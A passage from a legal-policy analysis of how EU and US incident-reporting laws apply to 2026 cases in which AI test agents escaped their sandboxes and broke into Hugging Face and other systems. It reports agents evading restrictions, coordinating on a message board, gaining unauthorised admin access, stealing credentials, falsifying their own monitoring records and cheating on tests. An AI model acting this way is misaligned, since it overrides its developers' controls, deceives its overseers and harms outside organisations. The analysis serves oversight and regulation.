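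The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. MLex (2026) pointed out that this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that it is unclear whether it covers a model that escapes from a contained test. The Act describes real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI intended its test to stay inside a laboratory, so the exclusion for real-world testing does not fit the Hugging Face incident well. It fits the UK AI Security Institute's test better, because the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access.

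Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". According to Bot Mutiny, he also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape during development as putting an agent into service. The Act's wording supports him, because it defines making a model available as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and nobody supplied the prototype to Hugging Face.

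The Commission has given two different answers about models that are still being tested. It told MLex that internal use of a model, including testing of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic had done, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident case by case. On that view, duties could apply before a model is released. But an unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and has an impact on the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

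The second answer is attractive as policy, but it needs a basis in the text of the law. The best candidate is the Commission's position that internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market when that use affects the rights of people in the EU. The Hugging Face incident affected EU customers, so the Commission could say that the test became such a use once the agents escaped. But a duty that begins only at the escape cannot have required the provider to prepare for one, so it would justify requiring a report but do little to justify penalties for weak precautions beforehand.

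Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case assessment "is not enough for legal certainty". He said the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be as broad as some fear. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, argued that the Act cannot have a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house fall outside the Act. Andrš notes that AI companies already rely heavily on AI in their research and development. An internal model that helps build a company's products has a stronger link to the market than one used only in tests.

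The EU AI Act's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, part of the Act's preamble, gives some support to the wider view because it ties reporting to cases in which "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. A duty that began only at release would not cover most incidents during development. However, a recital can only help interpret the articles and cannot create a duty that they leave out.

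Signatories to the Code commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and the Code's opening recitals expressly include development before a model goes on the market. This wording is a strong reason to report an incident involving a model that the provider later releases. It is a weaker reason if the model never reaches the market, because the Code defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, which depends on the Act's definition and its exception for research.

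The Code's definition of "model" is more useful for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model that took part in the Hugging Face intrusion. A single model can have many versions, including some with different safeguards. For assessing systemic risk, the term generally covers the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards, but under this definition the tested version and the one customers could buy were the same model. OpenAI would struggle to describe the chain of events in a report on GPT-5.6 Sol without describing what the prototype did.

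*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act but that future incidents may escape the duty. The role of GPT-5.6 Sol supports both points. If OpenAI had run the test with the prototype alone, the duty to report would have depended entirely on the disputed status of internal models. One of Anthropic's incidents raises this problem because it involved only an internal research model. On Scannell's reading, Anthropic did not have to report that incident to the AI Office. On the Commission's narrower reading, the duty would depend on whether the intrusion affected the EU market.

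### OpenAI's report on the wiki incident

OpenAI filed a report on the takeover of the German wiki, although nobody had shown measurable harm. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed the filing about two weeks after the story broke but would not say when the report had arrived, TNW reported. Judging whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay" requires that date. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly which obligation the report was meant to satisfy.

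The five-day deadline would apply if the agents' activity was a serious cybersecurity breach. DseWiki lets anyone edit its pages, so posting there was not in itself a break-in. The attempted tampering that the researchers found is stronger evidence of a breach, though OpenAI disputes that it was hacking. The 15-day deadline would apply if the activity caused serious harm to property or infringed rights, but thousands of unwanted posts on a nearly abandoned site are weak evidence of either. On the public facts, it is quite possible that no deadline applied.

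If a deadline did apply, its date would depend on when OpenAI learned of the incident. The researchers inferred that OpenAI staff had shut the agents down, and most of the activity stopped on 22 June. If staff knew by then, the two deadlines would have been 27 June and 7 July, roughly two months before the public learned of the incident. Counting from OpenAI's public confirmation on 5 September gives 10 and 20 September, but that is the latest possible starting point, and two of Reuters' sources said company officials had known for weeks. The dispute over scope also matters here, because OpenAI has not said whether the agents ran on a released model.

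Regnier said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise in them about the measures they plan to take. He also said that the Commission remained in close contact with OpenAI. These statements are not a finding that the report was late or inadequate, or that the law required it.

OpenAI did not file a report on every incident. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had submitted no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, which shares its name with a package service for the programming language Ruby. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the duty applies. OpenAI reported one incident without demonstrated harm and did not report another, and the Commission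 has not publicly explained which incidents must be reported. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still stated that companies decide how, when and what to report.

The wiki incident also tested the Code's rules on finding incidents. Signatories agree to review outside sources such as media reports, social media posts and research papers, and to tell users and other third parties how to report incidents. The agents' posts were on a public website for months before outside researchers exposed them, and the reporting period does not start until the provider is aware of the incident.

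### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Neither the Act nor the Code requires providers to report near misses separately. A provider includes them in a serious incident report only if its monitoring after release reveals a pattern connected to that incident. This is the ninth item on the list, so the provider can leave it until the final report. A model that never goes on sale has no such monitoring, so this item does not cover its near misses.

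Signatories must take near misses into account when they identify a model's systemic risks. They must also reassess their safety framework, the document that sets out how they manage those risks, if near misses suggest that the risks of one of their models are no longer acceptable. This includes near misses involving similar models, so a near miss at one developer can require another to reassess its framework. If a company then revises its framework, it must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of the revision's approval. The Office may therefore learn that a company has changed its framework without receiving a report on the near miss that led to the change.

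Most of OpenAI's warning signs in May and June, such as the agents' message board, would have counted as near misses at most, and so would not have required a report. The AI Office would have had little reason to ask about ExploitGym before the agents reached Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission's panel of independent scientists has also raised the concern that many incidents may go unreported. OpenAI's voluntary disclosure policy of September covers some behaviour of this kind, but OpenAI decides what falls under it.

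### Duties of the attacked organisation and the software vendor

EU law sets shorter reporting deadlines for the organisation under attack than for the model's provider. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main law on the cybersecurity of important services, covers sectors such as energy, health, banking and cloud computing, and mostly applies to medium-sized and large organisations. Under Article 23, these organisations must send their national cyber response team or another national authority an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others. NIS2 therefore covers some events that the AI Act would treat as near misses. Whether it covers Hugging Face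 depends on how national law classifies the company's hosting services.

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the organisation that controls the personal data must notify the data-protection authority of a breach within 72 hours, where feasible. If the breach puts people at high risk, the organisation must generally tell them too, under Article 34. Hugging Face would often be only a processor of the data that customers upload, handling it on their behalf. In that case it must alert the customer without undue delay, and the customer must notify the authority. Hugging Face would have to notify the authority itself if the breach involved its own users' account details.

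The Cyber Resilience Act covers companies that make software and connected devices, and its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. In July, before these duties began, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox through flaws in a software service. If it happened again, it would be unclear whether the flaws counted as actively exploited. Under the Act, a "malicious actor" must have used the vulnerability without the system owner's permission, and no court has decided whether an AI agent trying to pass a test qualifies as a malicious actor.

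## When an incident must be reported under US law

No general federal law requires frontier model developers to report attacks by their models. California, New York and Illinois require reports of a few kinds of event, but only California's law was in force when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems. The three states' shared definition of a reportable event is much narrower than the EU's and probably did not cover the Hugging Face incident.

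### What counts as a critical safety incident

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a "critical safety incident" in almost identical words. It is any one of four events:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
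- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

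The first three categories cover only incidents that cause actual harm. One injured person is enough for the first and third, but property damage alone counts only if it is catastrophic in scale. If an AI agent caused $900 million of damage in a cyberattack and injured nobody, its developer would ordinarily not have to report it unless the agent had also deceived the developer. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers uses a slightly wider definition that includes property damage resulting from the theft of a model's weights, but that definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects.

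New York Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

The states' reporting deadlines differ more than their definitions of an incident. California gives developers 15 days to report. New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) give them 72 hours. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

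| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Starting point | Developer discovers the incident | Developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief | Developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
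| Content | Date; why the event qualifies; short description; whether it involved internal use | Same four items | First three items; the reporting form also covers internal use |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

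Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that many of its duties start in 2028. The later date applies to safety frameworks and yearly audits. The section on incident reports has no start date of its own, so it should apply from 1 January 2027.

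Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the 72-hour period "considerably shorter" than California's. When the period starts may matter as much as how long it lasts. In New York and Illinois, facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred are enough to start it, so a developer cannot wait for certainty. California's period starts on "discovering" the incident, so a developer still investigating could say it has not yet discovered one.

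New York's law also has a geographical limit. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, whereas the drafters of SB 53 meant it to reach beyond California. A prototype that never left a Californian laboratory could therefore fall outside New York's law, even if it attacked a company in Manhattan. The developer could face a dispute over whether an escaped agent was "operating" in New York.

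All three states require every frontier developer to report incidents, but only large developers face penalties for failing to do so. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. A $1 million penalty is small for a company of OpenAI's size and far below the possible fine in the EU.

### The Hugging Face incident under the state definition

None of the first three categories fits the intrusion into Hugging Face, which injured nobody and caused limited financial loss. OpenAI did lose control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but loss of control counts only if someone is hurt. The remaining category covers deceptive models. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined whether the incident fits that category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a research group. They found that the incident might satisfy any one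 of the category's elements, but that it was far less clear whether it satisfied all of them, as the law requires.

The law's first condition is the use of deceptive techniques against the developer. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information, which could meet this condition. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might instead have simply used every available means of finishing the task. Public accounts in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

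In August, METR found that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, which strengthens the evidence on this point. OpenAI relies on such records to monitor its agents, so falsifying them comes close to the plain meaning of subverting a developer's monitoring.

The deception must also take place outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The Hugging Face attack began during an evaluation, ExploitGym, but that evaluation was meant to measure hacking skill against practice targets. Arnold and Llerena knew of nothing in its design that anticipated an attack on a real company. This element arguably favours a duty to report.

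The hardest element to satisfy is a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena accepted that a model able to hack on its own can do more harm, but pointed out that the same is true of most improvements in AI. They considered an intrusion with limited losses and no injuries far short of the mass casualties or enormous damage the statute describes.

The text requires the deception itself to demonstrate the increased catastrophic risk, because the model must deceive its developer "in a manner that demonstrates" that risk. The falsification that METR saw was on a small scale. The agents' hacking was alarming, and the incident involved two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control. METR's finding that about 700 agents joined the attack also gives some indication of how large such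 an attack could become. On this reading, however, OpenAI would still have had no duty to report, because the risk was evident from the hacking rather than the deception.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California's officials also concluded that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The same intrusion was probably reportable in the EU, where serious harm to property is enough to require a report, even if the model deceived no one.

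Arnold and Llerena also object to how the category works, because a developer often cannot tell whether its model was deceptive, or whether the risk has risen, until somebody investigates. Incident reports are meant to produce that kind of information. The dates in this case support their objection. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, and 15 days later was 4 August, but METR did not publish its findings about falsified records until 26 August. A developer in that position could file a report that might prove unnecessary, or wait and argue that it had not yet discovered a critical safety incident.

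A duty to report would not have made OpenAI speak sooner. It announced its role on 21 July, before even a 72-hour deadline counted from 20 July would have expired. Nor would the required report have revealed much, since California asks for little more than a date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena list the details that officials would need:

- how hard the sandbox was to escape, and what instructions and incentives the agents had
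- how the models' safeguards differed from those on public models
- how long the company took to detect and stop the attack, and to warn those affected
- whether it had seen similar behaviour before
- when and how it planned to resume testing

OpenAI voluntarily answered many of these questions in its August report, including the one about earlier warning signs. SB 53 would have allowed, but not required, OpenAI to add information to an initial report.

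The other incidents don't fit the state definition any better. Anthropic's models broke into real companies after being told to attack practice targets, but Anthropic's account describes mistakes about the setting and no attempt to deceive the company. The agents on the German wiki shared advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions, which is closer to subverting its controls. But posts on an almost unused website are weak evidence of a risk to 50 lives or a billion dollars of property.

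### Summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, whether or not an incident has occurred. They must do this every three months, unless they give Cal OES another reasonable schedule in writing. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page directs companies to a confidential portal for both these summaries and incident reports.

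This duty is more relevant to what went wrong at OpenAI. The law requires a developer's published safety framework to explain how it manages the risks of internal use, expressly including the risk that a model gets around oversight. By the end of June, OpenAI's staff had seen agents communicate through a message board, reach the internet without permission and probe the research network. If OpenAI had assessed these events and sent Cal OES a summary at the start of July, the state could have known about them a week before the attack on Hugging Face.

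A summary probably would not have contained them. The law covers "any assessment" that a developer makes but does not specify how thorough the assessment must be. Staff might also have seen the message board as a fault in a test rather than a sign of catastrophic risk. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the message board's significance, so anyone writing a summary for the state might have missed it too.

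Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty to report only what a company's own risk assessments find can give the company a reason to do fewer assessments, or less rigorous ones, if the law sets no minimum standard for them. SB 53 limits this problem a little by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks and barring them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

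Even a frank summary might not have stopped the test, because SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to suspend a test. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI mentioned the events of May and June. Starting in January 2027, Cal OES must publish yearly anonymised figures on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, but these need not cover the summaries.

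New York and Illinois will require similar summaries. New York gives its regulator more control, since a developer needs the regulator's agreement to use a different schedule. The regulator can also make rules that add reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident, so it could demand much fuller reports without new legislation.

### Cyber rules that bind the attacked organisation

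Existing federal cyber rules mostly bind the organisation whose systems an intruder enters. The broadest is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It gives covered organisations 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

Organisations have no duty to report incidents under CIRCIA until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026. Major federal rules normally take effect at least 60 days after publication, so even on that timetable the duty would have begun around the time of the July intrusion at the earliest.

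CISA's proposal covers organisations in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology, if they exceed the federal size limits for small businesses or meet other criteria for their sector. Whether Hugging Face is covered would depend on its size and on what it supplies and to whom. OpenAI might have to report as a victim of its own models, because its agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters on 19 July. CIRCIA excludes intrusions carried out in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner, such as ordinary security tests, but Hugging Face had not asked anyone to attack it.

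Hugging Face could not have identified whose model was responsible if it had reported promptly, and CIRCIA does not require the developer of an attacking model to supply that information.

Companies listed on US stock markets have a separate duty to their investors. Under rules the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, they must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The US attorney general can postpone disclosure that would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

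The SEC rule concerns incidents that endanger the listed company's own systems or data. If a listed developer's model broke into another company and left the developer's systems unharmed, the rule would not apply to the developer, although other securities rules might require it to disclose the legal and financial consequences if they were material. The rule does not cover private companies, but it does cover Meta, which is listed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta also disclosed a breakout by its models.

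Some government contractors have further reporting duties. Defence contractors, for example, generally have 72 hours to report incidents affecting systems that hold protected defence information. An AI developer with a military contract would have to report a breach of such a system, but not one that its model caused elsewhere.

Every state also has a law on breaches of personal data. California requires a business to notify affected residents within 30 days of discovering a breach, with some exceptions, and to notify the attorney general if more than 500 residents are affected. A business that only stores the data for someone else must tell the owner immediately. These laws cover specific kinds of information, such as social security numbers, medical records, or an email address together with its password. Hugging Face could therefore have to notify people because of the stolen credentials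 as well as the customer datasets.

None of these rules could easily replace the state reports on AI. California, New York and Illinois let a developer comply through a federal rule that their agencies have approved, but the rule must be at least substantially equivalent and address catastrophic risk from AI. CIRCIA, by contrast, was written for victims of ordinary cyberattacks.

### Proposals to change the trigger

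OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August, a month after announcing its role in the attack. OpenAI had once opposed the law, and Constantin described it as the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. It would define these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

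SB 53 already covers unreleased models that have passed its compute threshold, so OpenAI's wording would mainly change which kinds of events count. It does not require deaths, a billion-dollar loss or deception. It would cover both the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's most serious case, in which a model reached a company's live database. Because it refers to conduct that "could" compromise information, it might also cover some failed attempts.

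The wording would leave out other events. The German wiki was open to anyone and held no obvious secrets. Neither the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research systems nor most of the warning signs in May and June affected a third party. OpenAI has separately asked for stronger security throughout model development, which might address those internal failures but would not by itself create a duty to report them.

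Pho reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has said Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted his earlier and stronger bill, SB 1047. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. But when Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener credited the administration with helping the law to "promote innovation and establish guardrails", in a statement published by the Governor of California (2025).

SB 1047 would have made a report of the Hugging Face incident more likely. It would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in ways that no user had requested, or if important technical controls failed, and the incident fits both descriptions. However, the event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the incident increased that risk, as it could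 under SB 53, but it could not have relied on the absence of deception.

Newsom changed course after the incidents. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, including a "kill switch" like one in the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, published two months later in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development and a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January, promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

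Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, which followed on 7 December, would revise and rename SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), who strongly supports the bill, says in his commentary *RTFB* that it would place outside evaluators inside AI companies and lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations. That is the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A lower threshold would bring more models under the law but would not by itself have made the Hugging Face incident reportable, so the bill's changes to the definition of an incident matter more for such cases.

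*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before choosing stricter policies. It concludes that California must ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents, and must decide how to sort the reports it gets. This argument implies that if the year's most significant AI incidents produce no mandatory reports, the state is not gathering the evidence the law was meant to provide. One member of the writing group has since joined Cal OES and another has joined Anthropic.

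In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, summarises the bill. Large developers would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the secretary of homeland security ordered it. They would have to report five kinds of event:

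- ten or more deaths
- $100 million in damage
- a model's sabotage of an instruction to shut down
- a model's concealment of its abilities or actions from monitoring
- a loss-of-control scenario

The federal bill's damage threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, and the bill would cover loss of control even if it injured no one. But developers would have to report these events only if they occurred outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion is much broader than SB 53's, which covers deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI could argue that the whole Hugging Face attack was part of a structured test and therefore exempt. The sponsors cited the attack as an example of the danger, although the draft is dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed it.

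The sponsors could reply that a test stops being structured once the agents leave the sandbox. The bill would be clearer if it said so. Congress could keep the exemption for behaviour inside the test environment and end it when a model reaches an outsider's systems.

Arnold and Llerena would go further than OpenAI or the Kill Switch Act. They want reports of any event likely to change how the government or the public understands the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. They would require reports of loss of control and model theft even when no harm results. They would also let an agency adjust the list of reportable events by regulation, because an event that is surprising today may soon be routine.

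### The case for narrow triggers

California's legislators deliberately chose a narrow law. In 2025, the state's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier draft of SB 53 as a "light-touch approach" that relied on transparency and set no particular safety standards. According to its findings, the final law should alert officials to serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A definition limited to disasters and deception is consistent with that aim.

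The burden of reporting is a weak objection to SB 53's current report, since its four short items take little time to write. The objection becomes stronger if reports must also answer Arnold and Llerena's detailed questions, because the engineers best placed to answer them would be the same people trying to contain the incident. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring only a brief notice at first, with a full report after the emergency or when officials ask for one. The EU's Code of Practice already works in a similar way.

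Over-reporting is a more serious concern. METR has found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, so a duty to report every unexpected or deceptive act could produce far more reports than a state agency could read. Cal OES must review every report a developer submits. In September, companies and researchers were already investigating tens of thousands of security events, and an agency that received all of them might miss the few important ones.

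The number of reports Cal OES would receive depends on which events trigger the duty to report. For the cases that Anthropic found in July, a rule covering only actual access to outsiders' systems would have produced three reports, or six if the company had to report each run separately. Cal OES could handle that number. A rule covering every attempt to get around a restriction would have produced an unknown but probably much larger number.

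The risk that a duty to report will discourage testing is harder to remove. A test that finds nothing creates no duty to report. If each escape brings a report, an investigation and perhaps a lawsuit, a company may choose easier tests or look less carefully through its records. Anthropic found its three cases only because it decided to search.

This is a good argument against punishing companies for what they find, but a weaker one against requiring them to tell the government. Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could let companies anonymize and combine some reports, and should set minimum standards for testing so that companies cannot avoid reporting by testing less. Anonymous reports would suit near misses inside a sandbox, but not a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim needs to know whose model was responsible.

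## How the European Commission has investigated the incidents

By early December 2026, the European Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions about the incidents but had not opened proceedings against either. Asking questions is the mildest of its powers over providers of general-purpose models. It can also test a model, make a company's promises legally binding, take a model off the EU market and impose fines.

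### The sequence of powers

An investigation can begin with the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. RGPD's *Article 90*, a copy of the legal text, allows the panel to send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the test for systemic risk in Article 51. At least a simple majority of members must agree, or 31 if all 60 seats are filled, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). After informing the AI Board, on which the member states sit, the Commission may then use its other powers to assess the matter. It can also use those powers without an alert.

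| Power | When the Commission can use it | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | It needs documents or answers to assess compliance, or the Scientific Panel makes a substantiated request | Ask for more time; reply directly or through lawyers |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | Replies to formal requests are insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk | Object to the independence of the chosen experts |
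| Measures (Article 93) | It considers them necessary and appropriate; measures to reduce a systemic risk require an evaluation first | Offer commitments during talks |
| Fine (Article 101) | The provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act, or failed to supply information, access or measures | See the evidence, reply in writing and go to court |

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting information, access or a measure, but the provider cannot require one.

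Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 91*, each request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company remains fully responsible for what its lawyers send on its behalf.

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports that the Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a false or misleading answer. Article 101 of the AI Act, by contrast, allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, so a company that does not answer also risks a fine.

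### Testing a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. To check compliance, the Office must first have made a formal request and found the replies insufficient. Documents that a company volunteers do not satisfy this condition. To investigate a systemic risk, however, the Office can evaluate a model without an earlier request or an alert.

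The Commission adopted detailed rules for evaluations on 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow it to demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators can also ask to inspect and change the model's state while they interact with it. Their access may match or exceed what the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also tell the provider to switch off logs of what the evaluators do. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

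In an evaluation under Article 92, the Commission would decide what access it needed, and OpenAI would risk a fine if it refused. METR had much weaker access when it reviewed the Hugging Face incident on OpenAI's terms.

The Commission may appoint outside experts for an evaluation, but it must consider whether they are independent of the provider. It must check for shared staff or resources, and for contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate the choice of experts, because the groups that know frontier models best often work with the companies that make them. METR's free access to OpenAI's models during its review would not automatically disqualify it, but OpenAI or its critics could cite that access to question METR's independence.

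An evaluation would show how a model behaves, but the Commission would need to send requests for information to learn what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June and why they let the tests continue.

### Measures and commitments

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission "requests" measures, but these requests work much like orders because a provider that refuses risks a fine. It can ask a provider to:

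- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it

The first of these does not mention Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks, secure models and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking Article 55, but its clearest route to ordering OpenAI to build better sandboxes is a measure to reduce systemic risk. It would have to evaluate a model before ordering such a measure.

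A recall is poorly suited to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI never sold the prototype that did most of the damage, so the company cannot withdraw it from customers. The Commission could restrict GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and was on sale, but this would penalise customers for a test that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards. It would also leave OpenAI's testing methods unchanged.

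Commitments might solve more of the problem. During a structured dialogue about measures, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer to reduce that risk. OpenAI could, for example, offer to isolate its cyber tests from the internet and to stop them whenever agents gained unauthorised access. The Commission may then make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Article 93 does not require an evaluation first. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this procedure to EU competition law, under which a company can settle an investigation by promising to change its conduct, without a finding that it broke the law.

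The July rules also let the Commission issue interim orders, including orders that keep a model off the market. The Commission must first make a preliminary finding that the provider broke the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The rules allow such orders "before opening proceedings", so on a literal reading the Commission can no longer issue them once a formal case begins. A provider might challenge the power itself, because Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim orders and the Commission created the power through procedural rules.

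### Fines and formal proceedings

Published accounts disagree on the maximum fine for withholding information. Christoph gives it as 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million. The European Commission's *Article 101* contains no such lower tier. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for any of four failings:

- breaking the Act's rules for model providers
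- ignoring a request for information, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers
- failing to carry out a measure
- refusing access for an evaluation

The lower figures match a different article, which covers misleading information given to national authorities. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion that hid documents could face a fine of €600 million rather than €200 million. The €15 million figure is higher than the turnover-based figure only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

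The Commission can request information, test models and ask for measures without opening a formal proceeding, which is the procedure for imposing a fine. It may therefore be investigating even if it has not opened a proceeding. Opening one would not be a finding of guilt, and the Commission must close the case by a decision if it finds no grounds for a fine.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can see the documents the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole unredacted file if the Commission has their names in advance and they agree not to share its contents. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

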